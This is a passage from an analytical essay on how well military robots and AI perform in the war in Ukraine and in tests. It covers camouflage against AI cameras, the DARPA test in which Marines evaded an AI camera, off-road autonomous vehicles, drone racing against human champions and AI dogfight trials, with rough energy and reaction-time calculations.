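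Software can recover some of the loss. The Ukrainian company Ukrspecsystems has added camera modes for fog and dusk that sharpen the image without new hardware, according to tportal's *Ukrajinci opet pokazali da su maheri*. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, claims that Avengers detects camouflaged vehicles "even in fog, snow, or low light", but it doesn't cite a test. Stretching the contrast also amplifies the camera's noise, so beyond some distance no processing will help.

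Smoke works much like fog, although heat cameras can see through many ordinary smokes. Armies have special smokes that also block infrared. Heat shielding is difficult for anybody who has to move. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, and a marching one several times that. A covering that traps this heat gradually warms up, along with the person inside, and a covering colder than the ground shows up as a dark patch. Shielding probably works best for a person lying still for a short time.

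Decoys interfere with identification, the next step in the engagement chain. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Developers of recognition software told CSIS that it can recognize some decoys as fake, but CSIS also lists decoys among the things that confuse it. Whether a decoy fools the software probably depends on which decoys its developers have already seen.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

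In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in a cardboard box, a disguise that was new to the system. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, recounted the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, based on the recollections of Phil Root, a DARPA official. The system was part of Squad X, a programme to give infantry squads robots and sensors that would warn them of people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of it to provide training data.

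HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces a passage describing how, on the seventh day, engineers put the robot in the middle of a roundabout and challenged Marines to touch it undetected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

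These people didn't look like the walking people the system had learned to recognize. Engineers call this distributional shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. A human sentry would have been suspicious of a fir tree moving across a roundabout, even if he had never seen that happen before.

Still, the test was small and informal. Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 30 percent, and the pairs moved together, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts. The Marines knew where the robot was, and nobody was shooting at them. A plain motion detector might have caught them all. The date of the test is also unclear. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the programme's first experiment, in which robots found enemy positions before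 the enemy noticed the Marines, but doesn't mention the hiding game. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even weaker guide to what AI can do now.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

The obvious fix is to film the somersaults and retrain the model. Ukraine routinely does this kind of retraining. When a new kind of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates every station remotely. The team had earlier asked the military for help recording close fly-bys of missiles, because a missile sounds completely different near and far away, according to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles*.

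The Avengers team keeps a set of test images that don't appear in the training data. For a given tank, the set includes examples in different colours, in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone netting. In 2026 the defence ministry opened a secure facility where companies can train models on realistic battlefield data, and in August Britain signed an agreement for access to the Avengers database (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

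This is good evidence that developers can update models quickly, but much weaker evidence that the updated models detect people using new tricks. Showing that would require detection and false alarm rates from before and after retraining, measured on disguises absent from both versions' training data. Ukraine does not appear to have published such figures.

Retraining will probably help only partly. A Marine can think of a new disguise in an afternoon, while teaching listening posts the sound of a new drone takes a week. Footage from the front also mostly shows people whom somebody noticed. A soldier who crosses unseen adds nothing to the training data unless an analyst later works out where he was and goes back to the video. And a model trained to flag boxes and bushes as possible people will raise more false alarms where both are common.

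Crews can also spot possible hiding places without knowing what the disguise looks like, because a tree that wasn't there yesterday is suspicious in itself. The TAF manager told RBC-Ukraine that experienced reconnaissance crews fly over the same area for months and compare each view with the last, looking for new tracks, fresh digging and changes in the landscape. Shellfire, wind and snow also change the landscape, but a machine could plausibly do a lot of this comparing.

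### How closely the front is watched

Drones now watch a deep strip on both sides of the front. Ukraine's Drone Line project, which reinforced front-line brigades with specialised drone units, aimed to extend the "kill zone" from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the foremost enemy troops, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026). As a result, neither side can mass the infantry or heavy equipment for a breakthrough within 30 kilometres of the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*.

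Méheut and Konovalova's statement that anything moving in the zone "can be spotted and hit within seconds" may be true of a soldier who runs under a waiting drone, but it can't be true everywhere at once. A drone 1 kilometre up, with the 0.1-milliradian camera and a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, sees about 0.02 square kilometres at a time. It would need over 700 pictures to cover a strip 1 kilometre wide and 15 deep. At 2.2 seconds each, the time claimed for Avengers, that would take about 27 minutes, long enough for a man to walk more than a kilometre. More drones would shorten that time, though people hidden in woods or cellars would go unseen for longer.

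Russian infantry use these gaps. Since 2025 they have attacked mainly by infiltrating in groups of one to three men, using cover, concealment and underground passages. Ukrainian sources in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia’s new frontline tactics* described them walking several kilometres by night and hiding by day, carrying food and sometimes going unarmed. Near Pokrovsk, Russian commanders have sent soldiers one at a time.

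A Ukrainian officer put the infiltrators' losses at 60 to 70 percent before they reach the line of contact, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer*. This is one officer's estimate of his enemy's losses, and he can't easily count the men he never saw. But if it is about right, surveillance doesn't have to be very tight to cause such losses. A 10 percent chance of being killed in each kilometre gives a 65 percent chance of being killed over 10 kilometres. At that rate, if five men set out separately, there is nearly a 90 percent chance that at least one arrives.

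By August 2026 some groups were getting much further. Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026) described raids by both armies that sometimes went more than 10 kilometres deep. In many sectors the two sides' positions were intermixed, and villages changed hands several times a week. Identification is harder in these conditions because a person's position no longer shows which side he is on, and a man carrying only food may look like a villager. The raids can also threaten drone operators. A robot force would have no operators to lose, but infiltrators could still attack its launch sites, relays and charging points.

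## Crossing rough ground: a 64-kilometre robot evacuation and legged robots

A robot that has found someone still has to reach them. Some of the longest drives by ground robots in Ukraine have been rescues. In November 2025 the First Separate Medical Battalion announced that one of its robots had brought a wounded soldier out of a Russian-held settlement, 33 days after he was injured. According to the battalion's post, quoted in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*, the route was 64 kilometres long, the mission took 5 hours 58 minutes, and the robot averaged 13 kilometres an hour with a top speed of 29.

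The robot, Maul, is an armoured capsule on the frame of a quad bike. On the way in it hit an anti-personnel mine, and it drove 37 of the 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. The soldier climbed into the capsule and closed it himself, the battalion's spokesman said in CBS News' *Robot rescues Ukrainian soldier trapped 33 days behind Russian lines*. On the way back a Russian drone dropped a munition on the robot, but the armour protected the soldier. Six earlier attempts had failed and six robots had been lost, according to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025).

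The reported average speed doesn't match the distance and time, since 64 kilometres in 5 hours 58 minutes is 10.7 kilometres an hour. The battalion may have counted only the time when the robot was moving, which would leave about an hour for loading and stops. However, ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a different rescue with exactly the same distance and duration, an average of 14 kilometres an hour and a top speed of 34. Two six-hour missions are unlikely to match to the minute, so figures from one rescue may have ended up in the report of the other.

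Even 10.7 kilometres an hour is more than twice the pace of a soldier carrying 30 kilograms along a road, and that soldier would need two or three days to cover the whole route.

People did the driving, however. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) describes a later rescue by the battalion, which a reporter watched from the control room. The crew spent the day plotting a 20-kilometre route around mines, mud and barbed wire, and memorised landmarks from film of an earlier run. During the mission, navigators called out the turns and told the operator which side of the road to use. He steered around every stone and bottle in case it was a mine. His commands took about a quarter of a second to take effect, during which a robot moving at 29 kilometres an hour travels 2 metres. After three hours he was exhausted and a colleague took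 over.

Successful rescues also make the news more readily than failed ones. Ground robots carry out at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). When Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade ran thirteen robot models over a course meant to resemble combat, five finished. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground drones travel 56 km to evacuate two wounded Ukrainian soldiers* (2026) describes a 56-kilometre evacuation in which a mine destroyed the first robot and the second got tangled in obstacles on its way back.

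### Energy and range

Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses per unit of weight and distance:

C = E / (mgd)

Here E is the energy used, m the machine's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and d the distance. The units cancel, so C is a plain number. Rearranging the formula gives the range of a machine whose battery holds energy E:

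range = E / (C × mg)

A 5-kilowatt-hour battery holds 18 million joules. A 500-kilogram robot weighs about 4,900 newtons, so if C is 0.15 it must overcome about 735 newtons of resistance. Dividing the energy by the resistance gives a range of about 24 kilometres. If the robot has to come back, it can go only about 12 kilometres out.

The ground matters enormously. These are rough values for the same robot on wheels.

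| Surface | Coefficient | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmac | 0.02 | 183 km |
| Firm dirt track | 0.05 | 73 km |
| Soft or broken ground | 0.15 | 24 km |
| Deep mud or loose sand | 0.30 | 12 km |

All these ranges are optimistic if the coefficient covers only the resistance of level ground. If the motor and gears waste 30 percent of the energy, the 24-kilometre range falls to 17. A steady climb of 1 metre in 10 adds about 0.1 to the coefficient, which would cut the original 24 kilometres to about 15. Radios, cameras and computers drawing 200 watts for six hours would use nearly a quarter of the battery.

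At a coefficient of 0.15, the 64-kilometre rescue would take about 13 kilowatt-hours, or perhaps 90 kilograms of batteries. About six litres of diesel could do the same work, even in a small engine that wastes most of the fuel's energy as heat. In ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025), the battalion's engineers gave other reasons for choosing a combustion engine. Cold drains batteries, and they say electric robots reach at most 35 kilometres an hour, while Maul can reach 70. Ukrainska Pravda gives much lower usual speeds of 5 to 7 kilometres an hour for electric robots and 15 for Maul. But the engine is loud and hot, which makes it easier for microphones and heat cameras to detect.

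### Wheels, tracks and legs

On firm ground, wheels usually need the least energy. On soft ground they sink, because they press the robot's weight onto a small area. If each of four wheels touches the ground over 200 square centimetres, a 500-kilogram robot exerts a pressure of about 61 kilopascals. Two tracks, each with a ground contact area 1.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, reduce this to about 10 kilopascals. But tracks have more friction and more moving parts than wheels, and they can come off, as happened with some of the robots that the medical battalion tried before it built Maul.

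Neither guarantees that a robot won't get stuck in mud. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes a robot that got stuck in an open field with a casualty on board and stayed there until a second, smaller robot pulled it out.

A wheel struggles with a step higher than its own radius, whereas a legged robot needs only a series of footholds and can step over whatever lies between them. But a legged robot has to use energy to hold itself up and swing its legs, and it can fall over.

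The best four-legged robots learn to walk by reinforcement learning. Software tries out movements in a simulator, receives a reward for those that keep the robot upright and moving, and repeats this until it copes with slopes, steps and slippery ground. Engineers at ETH Zurich trained their quadruped ANYmal this way and took it up a Swiss hill on a 2.2-kilometre path with 120 metres of climbing. It finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggested for people. The software placed the feet while a person steered. Later software for the same robot chose its own way over an indoor course of boxes and gaps at up to 2 metres a second. Quadrupeds can therefore now climb and jump in ways that wheeled robots can't, though an indoor obstacle course is still very different from a trench full of wire.

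Humanoid robots have quickly become much faster at running on roads. At the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds to cover 21.1 kilometres, just under 8 kilometres an hour, and only six of 20 teams finished, UNB (2026) reports. A year later, more than 100 teams entered. A remote-controlled robot made by the phone company Honor finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, and another that steered itself took 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to CGTN (2026). The self-steering robot averaged about 25 kilometres an hour and was several minutes faster than the human world record.

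The organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which turned 48:19 into 57:59 and gave the autonomous robot the title. The two raw times differed by only 4 percent, so steering itself slowed the robot very little on a marked course. But the conditions were easy. The robots ran in lanes separate from the human runners, China Daily (2026) reports, and the "more than ten types of terrain" that Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) mentions include flat roads, slopes, curves and narrow sections. Honor gave its robot legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid cooling system, an engineer explained in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). A robot built for that race may be no better than its rivals at carrying ammunition across a ploughed field.

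Armies have tried legged robots with mixed results. The US Marines tested the LS3, a petrol-driven robot mule meant to carry about 180 kilograms, and shelved it in 2015 largely because its engine was loud enough to give away their position. A quieter electric quadruped could carry only about a tenth as much. Ukrainian soldiers tested remotely controlled robot dogs from a British supplier in 2024, mainly for scouting. The American start-up Foundation says it sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials in early 2026, but this is weak evidence that they are useful there. Wheeled and tracked machines still do nearly all the work that ground robots do at the front.

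### Driving off road without an operator

Self-driving cars benefit from the work people have done to make roads predictable, with smooth surfaces, marked lanes, good maps and other drivers who mostly follow rules. Off the road, software has to deal with uneven ground, hundreds of obstacles and incomplete maps, with no road network or driving rules, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles*.

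Many of the obstacles are also ambiguous. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, point out that software which judges the ground by shape alone mistakes tall grass for something solid. If it learns to drive through grass, it may also drive into the rock hidden there. Ditches are worse, because from a distance there is almost nothing to see. A sensor at height h, looking across a ditch of width w at distance D, sees down the far wall only to a depth of about

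visible depth ≈ hw / D

A sensor mounted 2 metres up and 20 metres from a ditch 1 metre wide can see only the top 10 centimetres of the ditch's far wall. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour on loose ground needs roughly 18 metres to stop, including half a second to react. At twice that speed it needs about 60 metres, and at that distance the sensor would see only about 3 centimetres of the wall.

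The main test of off-road autonomy has been RACER, a programme that DARPA began in 2021 to develop driving software for any suitably equipped military vehicle. In the first phase, DARPA aimed for an average speed of 18 kilometres an hour with no more than one human intervention every 2 kilometres. It described two of the later experiments in *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). The table compares them with the trial by Triest and colleagues, who used a full-size all-terrain vehicle, and with a Ukrainian combat mission reported in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*.

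| Test | Distance | Average speed | Top speed | Supervision and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, Mojave Desert, March 2023 | 396 km in more than 55 runs | 16 km/h | about 40 km/h | Safety operator in a vehicle behind |
| RACER, Texas, late 2023 | over 240 km in more than 30 runs | – | 48 km/h | Nobody aboard, no practice on the courses |
| Triest and colleagues, snowy test site | 1.4 km course, four versions of the software | 16–19 km/h | 25–28 km/h | Safety operator, training data from the same site |
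| Ukrainian National Guard, 2026 | nearly 20 km | – | – | Soldiers scanned the route beforehand |

The Texas experiment is probably the most impressive, because the teams had never seen the ground or any sensor data from it, and their vehicles did equally well at night. DARPA's announcements omit the number of interventions, which matters most for a robot force. Triest and colleagues reported that their safety operator stepped in between one and four times over the 1.4 kilometres, depending on the version of the software. The most cautious version needed one intervention and hit nothing, while two of the others hit man-made obstacles. One of those two versions drove into traffic cones, which were not in the training data. The failure resembles that of the camera that missed Marines in a cardboard box, and an enemy could cause it deliberately by putting out cones.

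If a robot needs help at random on average once every L kilometres, its chance of covering d kilometres without any is

P(no help) = e^(−d/L)

If the vehicle needs an intervention every 2 kilometres on average, its chance of driving 20 kilometres without one is about 1 in 22,000. For a 50% chance of covering the 64 kilometres of the Ukrainian rescue, it would have to average 92 kilometres between interventions. These figures somewhat understate what the software can do, because a safety operator steps in before collisions that might have been harmless. Triest and colleagues think better planning and backtracking would fix many of the cases where the vehicle got stuck. A robot force could also accept vehicle losses that a university couldn't afford.

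Some experiments make the task easier still. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size vehicle drove itself with a safety driver on board, using a precise satellite position and a three-dimensional map of the terrain and obstacles made in advance. Such a test is good evidence about control, such as how to take a slope without rolling over, but it doesn't test whether the vehicle can detect the slope.

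RACER finished with trials closer to real use. In November 2025 American soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). The programme's manager said that robots could take over scouts' trips of 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory, and that engineers could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. Overland AI, a company that grew out of the programme, supplied four vehicles for another exercise. The company claims in ASDNews' *Overland AI completes successful deployment with 3rd Brigade, 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) that the vehicles took supplies 8 kilometres to a sniper team while soldiers used one of them as a decoy. In both exercises people set the task, and nobody fired live ammunition at the robots.

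The Ukrainian mission took place under combat conditions, and the unit involved says that nobody steered the robot. But soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it. A robot force attacking somewhere new would need a drone or another robot to do that first, and later shelling would make the model less accurate. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that the crew also watched for mines and Russian drones. The software replaced remote steering, which is tedious and fails when the radio link fails, but people still handled many of the threats that could destroy the robot.

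Several units and companies want credit for being first. The manufacturer Tencore says that AI drove its robots along a front-line route for 17 hours (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). The company had earlier called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first. Whoever was first, the technology was in use at the front by late 2026, at least on routes that people had prepared.

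### Flying over the ground

Parakilas objects that infantry can climb, jump and wade where robots can't, and this is still mostly true of the robots armies use. A soldier can get over a wall, squeeze through a cellar window and cross a stream without anyone scanning the route first. Legged robots can do some of this in tests, and UNN's *For the first time in the world, Ukrainian military personnel evacuated* links to a report of an amphibious ground robot that delivered cargo over more than 40 kilometres of land and water. Neither kind of robot comes close to matching an infantryman's range of movement.

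A robot force could fly over rough ground instead of crossing it. In October 2026 Ukraine announced that a heavy six-rotor drone had lifted out a wounded soldier whom ground robots couldn't reach because of mines and Russian drones. According to the manufacturer's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier* (2026), the drone covered 62 kilometres in just under 1 hour 15 minutes, or 50 kilometres an hour. That is nearly five times as fast as the Maul rescue over almost the same distance. Drones can also carry small ground robots over obstacles and into attacks.

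The airlift took a lot of human help. One drone brought the soldier a harness, his comrades talked him through attaching it, and other people watched the airspace and ran electronic warfare equipment throughout the flight. The manufacturer's co-founder called the method a last resort.

Flight is an expensive way to carry weight. For a drone hovering on given rotors, the power needed rises with weight to the power 1.5:

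P ∝ (mg)^1.5

A load that doubles the total weight therefore takes 2.8 times the power and cuts the hovering time to about 35 percent of what it was. Flying forward also takes a lot of energy. A 10-kilogram drone that draws 1,200 watts at 54 kilometres an hour has a cost of transport of about 0.8, more than five times that of the ground robot in the earlier example. Larger batteries help only up to a point, because the drone has to lift them. A ground robot can also wait beside a road for days with little more than its radio on, whereas a drone would have to land to do this and would lose its view from the air.

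Weather also limits drones. A drone that flies at 54 kilometres an hour in still air takes about 22 minutes to fly 10 kilometres out and 10 back. With a wind of 36 kilometres an hour along the route, the same trip takes 40 minutes, because the drone loses much more time flying into the wind than it gains flying with it. Ice on the propellers reduces lift, and rain or fog can blind the cameras a drone needs to steer.

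Indoors, drones lose satellite positioning and often their radio link, and their downwash stirs up dust in front of the camera. A drone small enough to pass easily through a doorway can't carry much, and its battery usually lasts minutes rather than hours. Cages around the propellers let it survive bumping into walls, but they add weight. The drone may also be unable to open a closed door, which a soldier can do easily.

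## Reacting faster than a person: drone races and air combat trials

Once a robot and a soldier can see each other, whichever responds first has an advantage, and computers respond much faster than people. The delay between an event and the response to it, called latency, has four parts: sensing the event, interpreting the signal, deciding what to do, and moving.

The table compares rough textbook values for a person pressing a button with figures for MonoRace, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology (Bahnam, Ferede et al., *MonoRace*, 2026).

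| Stage | Person | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 30–50 ms for the eye's signal to reach the brain | up to 11 ms until the camera takes its next picture |
| Computing | 50–100 ms to register a simple signal | about 17 ms to transfer and process the picture |
| Deciding | about 50 ms for one practised response | 2 ms per control cycle |
| Moving | 40–60 ms for nerves and muscles to act | 25 ms for the motors to make about 63 percent of a change in speed |

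The person needs a total of roughly 220 milliseconds to react, and the drone needs about 55. The drone spends nearly half of that time spinning its motors up or down, which a faster computer can't shorten. The drone measures its own rotation and acceleration at least a thousand times a second, so it can correct a wobble sooner than it can respond to something it sees.

The person's figures assume an expected signal and only one possible response. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, n:

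t ≈ a + b log₂ n

Here a is the time for a single response, and b is often about 0.15 seconds. Choosing among eight responses would therefore add about 0.45 seconds, twice the original delay.

### What a faster reaction buys

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 5 metres in a human's quarter of a second, but only 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds. If an obstacle appears at distance D, a drone with speed v, latency t and sideways acceleration a can move aside by about

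sideways movement ≈ ½a(D/v − t)²

Suppose an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead, half a second away, and the drone can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity. With a latency of 40 milliseconds, it can move 3.2 metres aside before reaching the obstacle. With a human pilot's latency of a quarter of a second, it can move only 0.9 metres, which may not be enough to miss a tree. If the obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the faster reaction adds only 9 percent to the distance the drone can move aside. Reaction speed is therefore a much larger advantage in the last half-second than when there are several seconds to spare.

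### Swift against three champions

Drone racing is a good test of reactions because pilots fly small aircraft through a series of gates at over 100 kilometres an hour. Autonomous drones used to be much slower than human pilots. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (Hanover et al., 2023) describes a 2019 contest in which a professional pilot finished the course in 6 seconds and the best autonomous drone took 11.

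Three years later a drone called Swift raced human champions and won most of its races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its training. In a simulator, 100 virtual drones practised the course in parallel. The software earned points for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing. It completed 100 million practice steps in 50 minutes on one workstation.

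Simulators, though, miss some of the ways real air pushes a drone around, and motion blur throws off the drone's estimate of its position. The team therefore made three flights on the track with the real drone, about 50 seconds in all, while cameras in the hall recorded its true position. They measured how these flights differed from the simulation, added the differences to the simulator and trained the software further. In simulated tests, Swift completed the course in every setting. Three competing methods could also fly it under ideal conditions, but none completed a lap once the team made either the physics or the sensing realistic.

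Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift. Swift no longer used the hall's cameras in the races. It beat Alex Vanover in five races out of nine, Thomas Bitmatta in four out of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six out of nine. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

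Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is a narrow margin. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about a fifth of the time. But Swift was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten losses. In four it collided with the other drone, and in four it hit a gate.

Swift's faster reactions seem to explain only part of its lead. Kaufmann and colleagues put Swift's latency at 40 milliseconds and the pilots' at 220. The second figure comes from *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, 2021), which measured the lag between eye movements and steering commands in 21 experienced pilots. That lag isn't quite the time a pilot needs to respond to a surprise. The pilots also looked at gates up to 1.5 seconds before reaching them, so on a familiar course they could prepare for each turn. At the start signal, where nobody could look ahead, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the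 humans on average, which would explain about a quarter of its half-second lead. Much of the rest came from flying tighter turns and keeping the motors closer to their limits, which depends more on planning and control than on reflexes.

The human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, but nobody had trained Swift to recover from a crash. Its vision software depended on the track looking as it had in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the software fail. Swift also took no account of its opponent, so it kept taking the same risks even with a clear lead, when a human pilot could slow down to avoid a crash.

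### The Abu Dhabi races

Swift had raced in its makers' hall. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a more independent contest in April 2025, for which it supplied the drones and chose the course. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, with no satellite navigation or external tracking, and teams could not measure the track precisely. According to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), the track was 170 metres long and its gates were 1.5 metres square.

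MonoRace won the time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race, though he dates the win to November 2025. MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while the best time listed for any other racer in the knockout was 19.14. The organisers recorded no time for either side in the final. The three champions have no recorded times in the heats they lost to MonoRace, so it probably also benefited from human crashes or unfinished runs.

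Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the control software and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The version that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened when violent turns overloaded the motion sensor, and it finished all three flights made after the team corrected for this. Their most reliable version finished 88 percent of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. MonoRace could complete the course with half of its camera images corrupted, but in a race among four autonomous drones it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft.

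A human, MinChan Kim, won the rematch in January 2026, beating the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final under similar sensor rules. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, gives the score as 5–4. TII had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.03 seconds, but its drone hit a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover.

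Khaleej Times reported that Kim often let the autonomous drone go ahead and flew carefully behind it until it made a mistake. A TII researcher told the newspaper that the autonomous drone was sensitive to unfamiliar lighting and to turbulence from other aircraft. In a four-drone race earlier that day, two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from the same institute, had listed races with several humans and robots among the field's unsolved problems.

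These crashes might not matter to a robot force. A racing drone that hits a gate loses, but an attack drone is usually destroyed when it strikes anyway, and an army could send more. The course is a bigger problem for comparing racing with combat. Swift and MonoRace both had a map of the gates, which stayed where they were, and MonoRace's vision software depended on their rectangular shape. In a wood or a ruined building, the drone would have to find the gaps, and defenders might string nets across them.

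### Dogfights against a program

The US military has tested software in mock air combat, where opponents react to its moves. In August 2020, DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials pitted programs from eight teams against one another in simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, and both sides had only guns.

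The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and motion, even when a real pilot would have lost sight of it. The program also took head-on shots at close range, which training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The 5–0 score is good evidence that software can manoeuvre and aim quickly when it has complete information about its target. It provides almost no evidence about detection or identification, the first two steps of the engagement chain.

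AI soon moved from simulation to real aircraft, first flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The following year the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such test within visual range. Over 21 test flights, the program progressed from defensive manoeuvres to passes at 1,200 miles (about 1,900 kilometres) an hour, less than half a mile apart, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. If that was the jets' closing speed, they got 134 metres closer every quarter of a second.

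The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. Kaye's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not say who won. The programme's manager told Defense News that the tests were "not primarily about dogfighting" but about building trust in AI. The tests are therefore strong evidence that software can fly a fighter safely near another one, but they provide no evidence that it beats a human pilot in a dogfight.

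The Air Force has since worked on the missing sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A located a T-38 training jet with its own infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. It flew 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). An intercept here means getting into position without firing. The company doesn't give the number of attempts. The X-62A will get a radar next, according to the Test Pilot School's statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

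The Air Force began testing autonomy on additional modified F-16s in the summer of 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and that DARPA's next step was combat at longer distances. Faster reactions should help less at those distances, because a missile may take a minute or more to arrive.

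### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, according to Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and spoke to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. On an American warship, the crew can switch on a mode in which the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself. Some tanks carry smaller systems, such as Israel's Trophy, which detects an approaching rocket by radar and fires a burst of metal at it.

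People are too slow to shoot down a rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away. At 300 metres a second, the grenade arrives in a third of a second. A gunner who reacted in a quarter of a second would have less than a tenth of a second left to aim and fire.

The task is also unusually easy to define. Very little apart from a weapon flies straight at a tank at 300 metres a second, so the system can identify a threat mostly by its speed and direction. People choose when to switch the system on, and a mistaken shot over empty sea wastes ammunition but may harm nobody. Speed and direction don't show whether a person on foot is a threat, because soldiers, farmers and prisoners all walk at about the same pace.

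Even this narrow task can go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an incoming missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Scharre also notes that automated modes of air and missile defence have seen little use in war, so their long service is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem.

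A robot force could use such defences to protect its vehicles from rockets, which is probably the most direct military use of machine reflexes. But human armies already have them, and a crewed tank with Trophy reacts to a rocket just as fast as an uncrewed one.

### Would faster reactions win a ground fight?

In an invented example, a soldier and an armed robot come into view of each other 50 metres apart. The soldier takes 1 second to recognise the robot, 0.25 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to aim, so he fires after 2 seconds. The robot reacts in 0.05 seconds and aims in 0.5. If it recognises him in 0.2 seconds, it fires after 0.75 seconds and probably wins. If recognition takes 2.2 seconds, the time Ukraine claims Avengers needs to detect a vehicle, the robot fires after 2.75 seconds and probably loses. Reducing the robot's reaction time to zero would change neither result.

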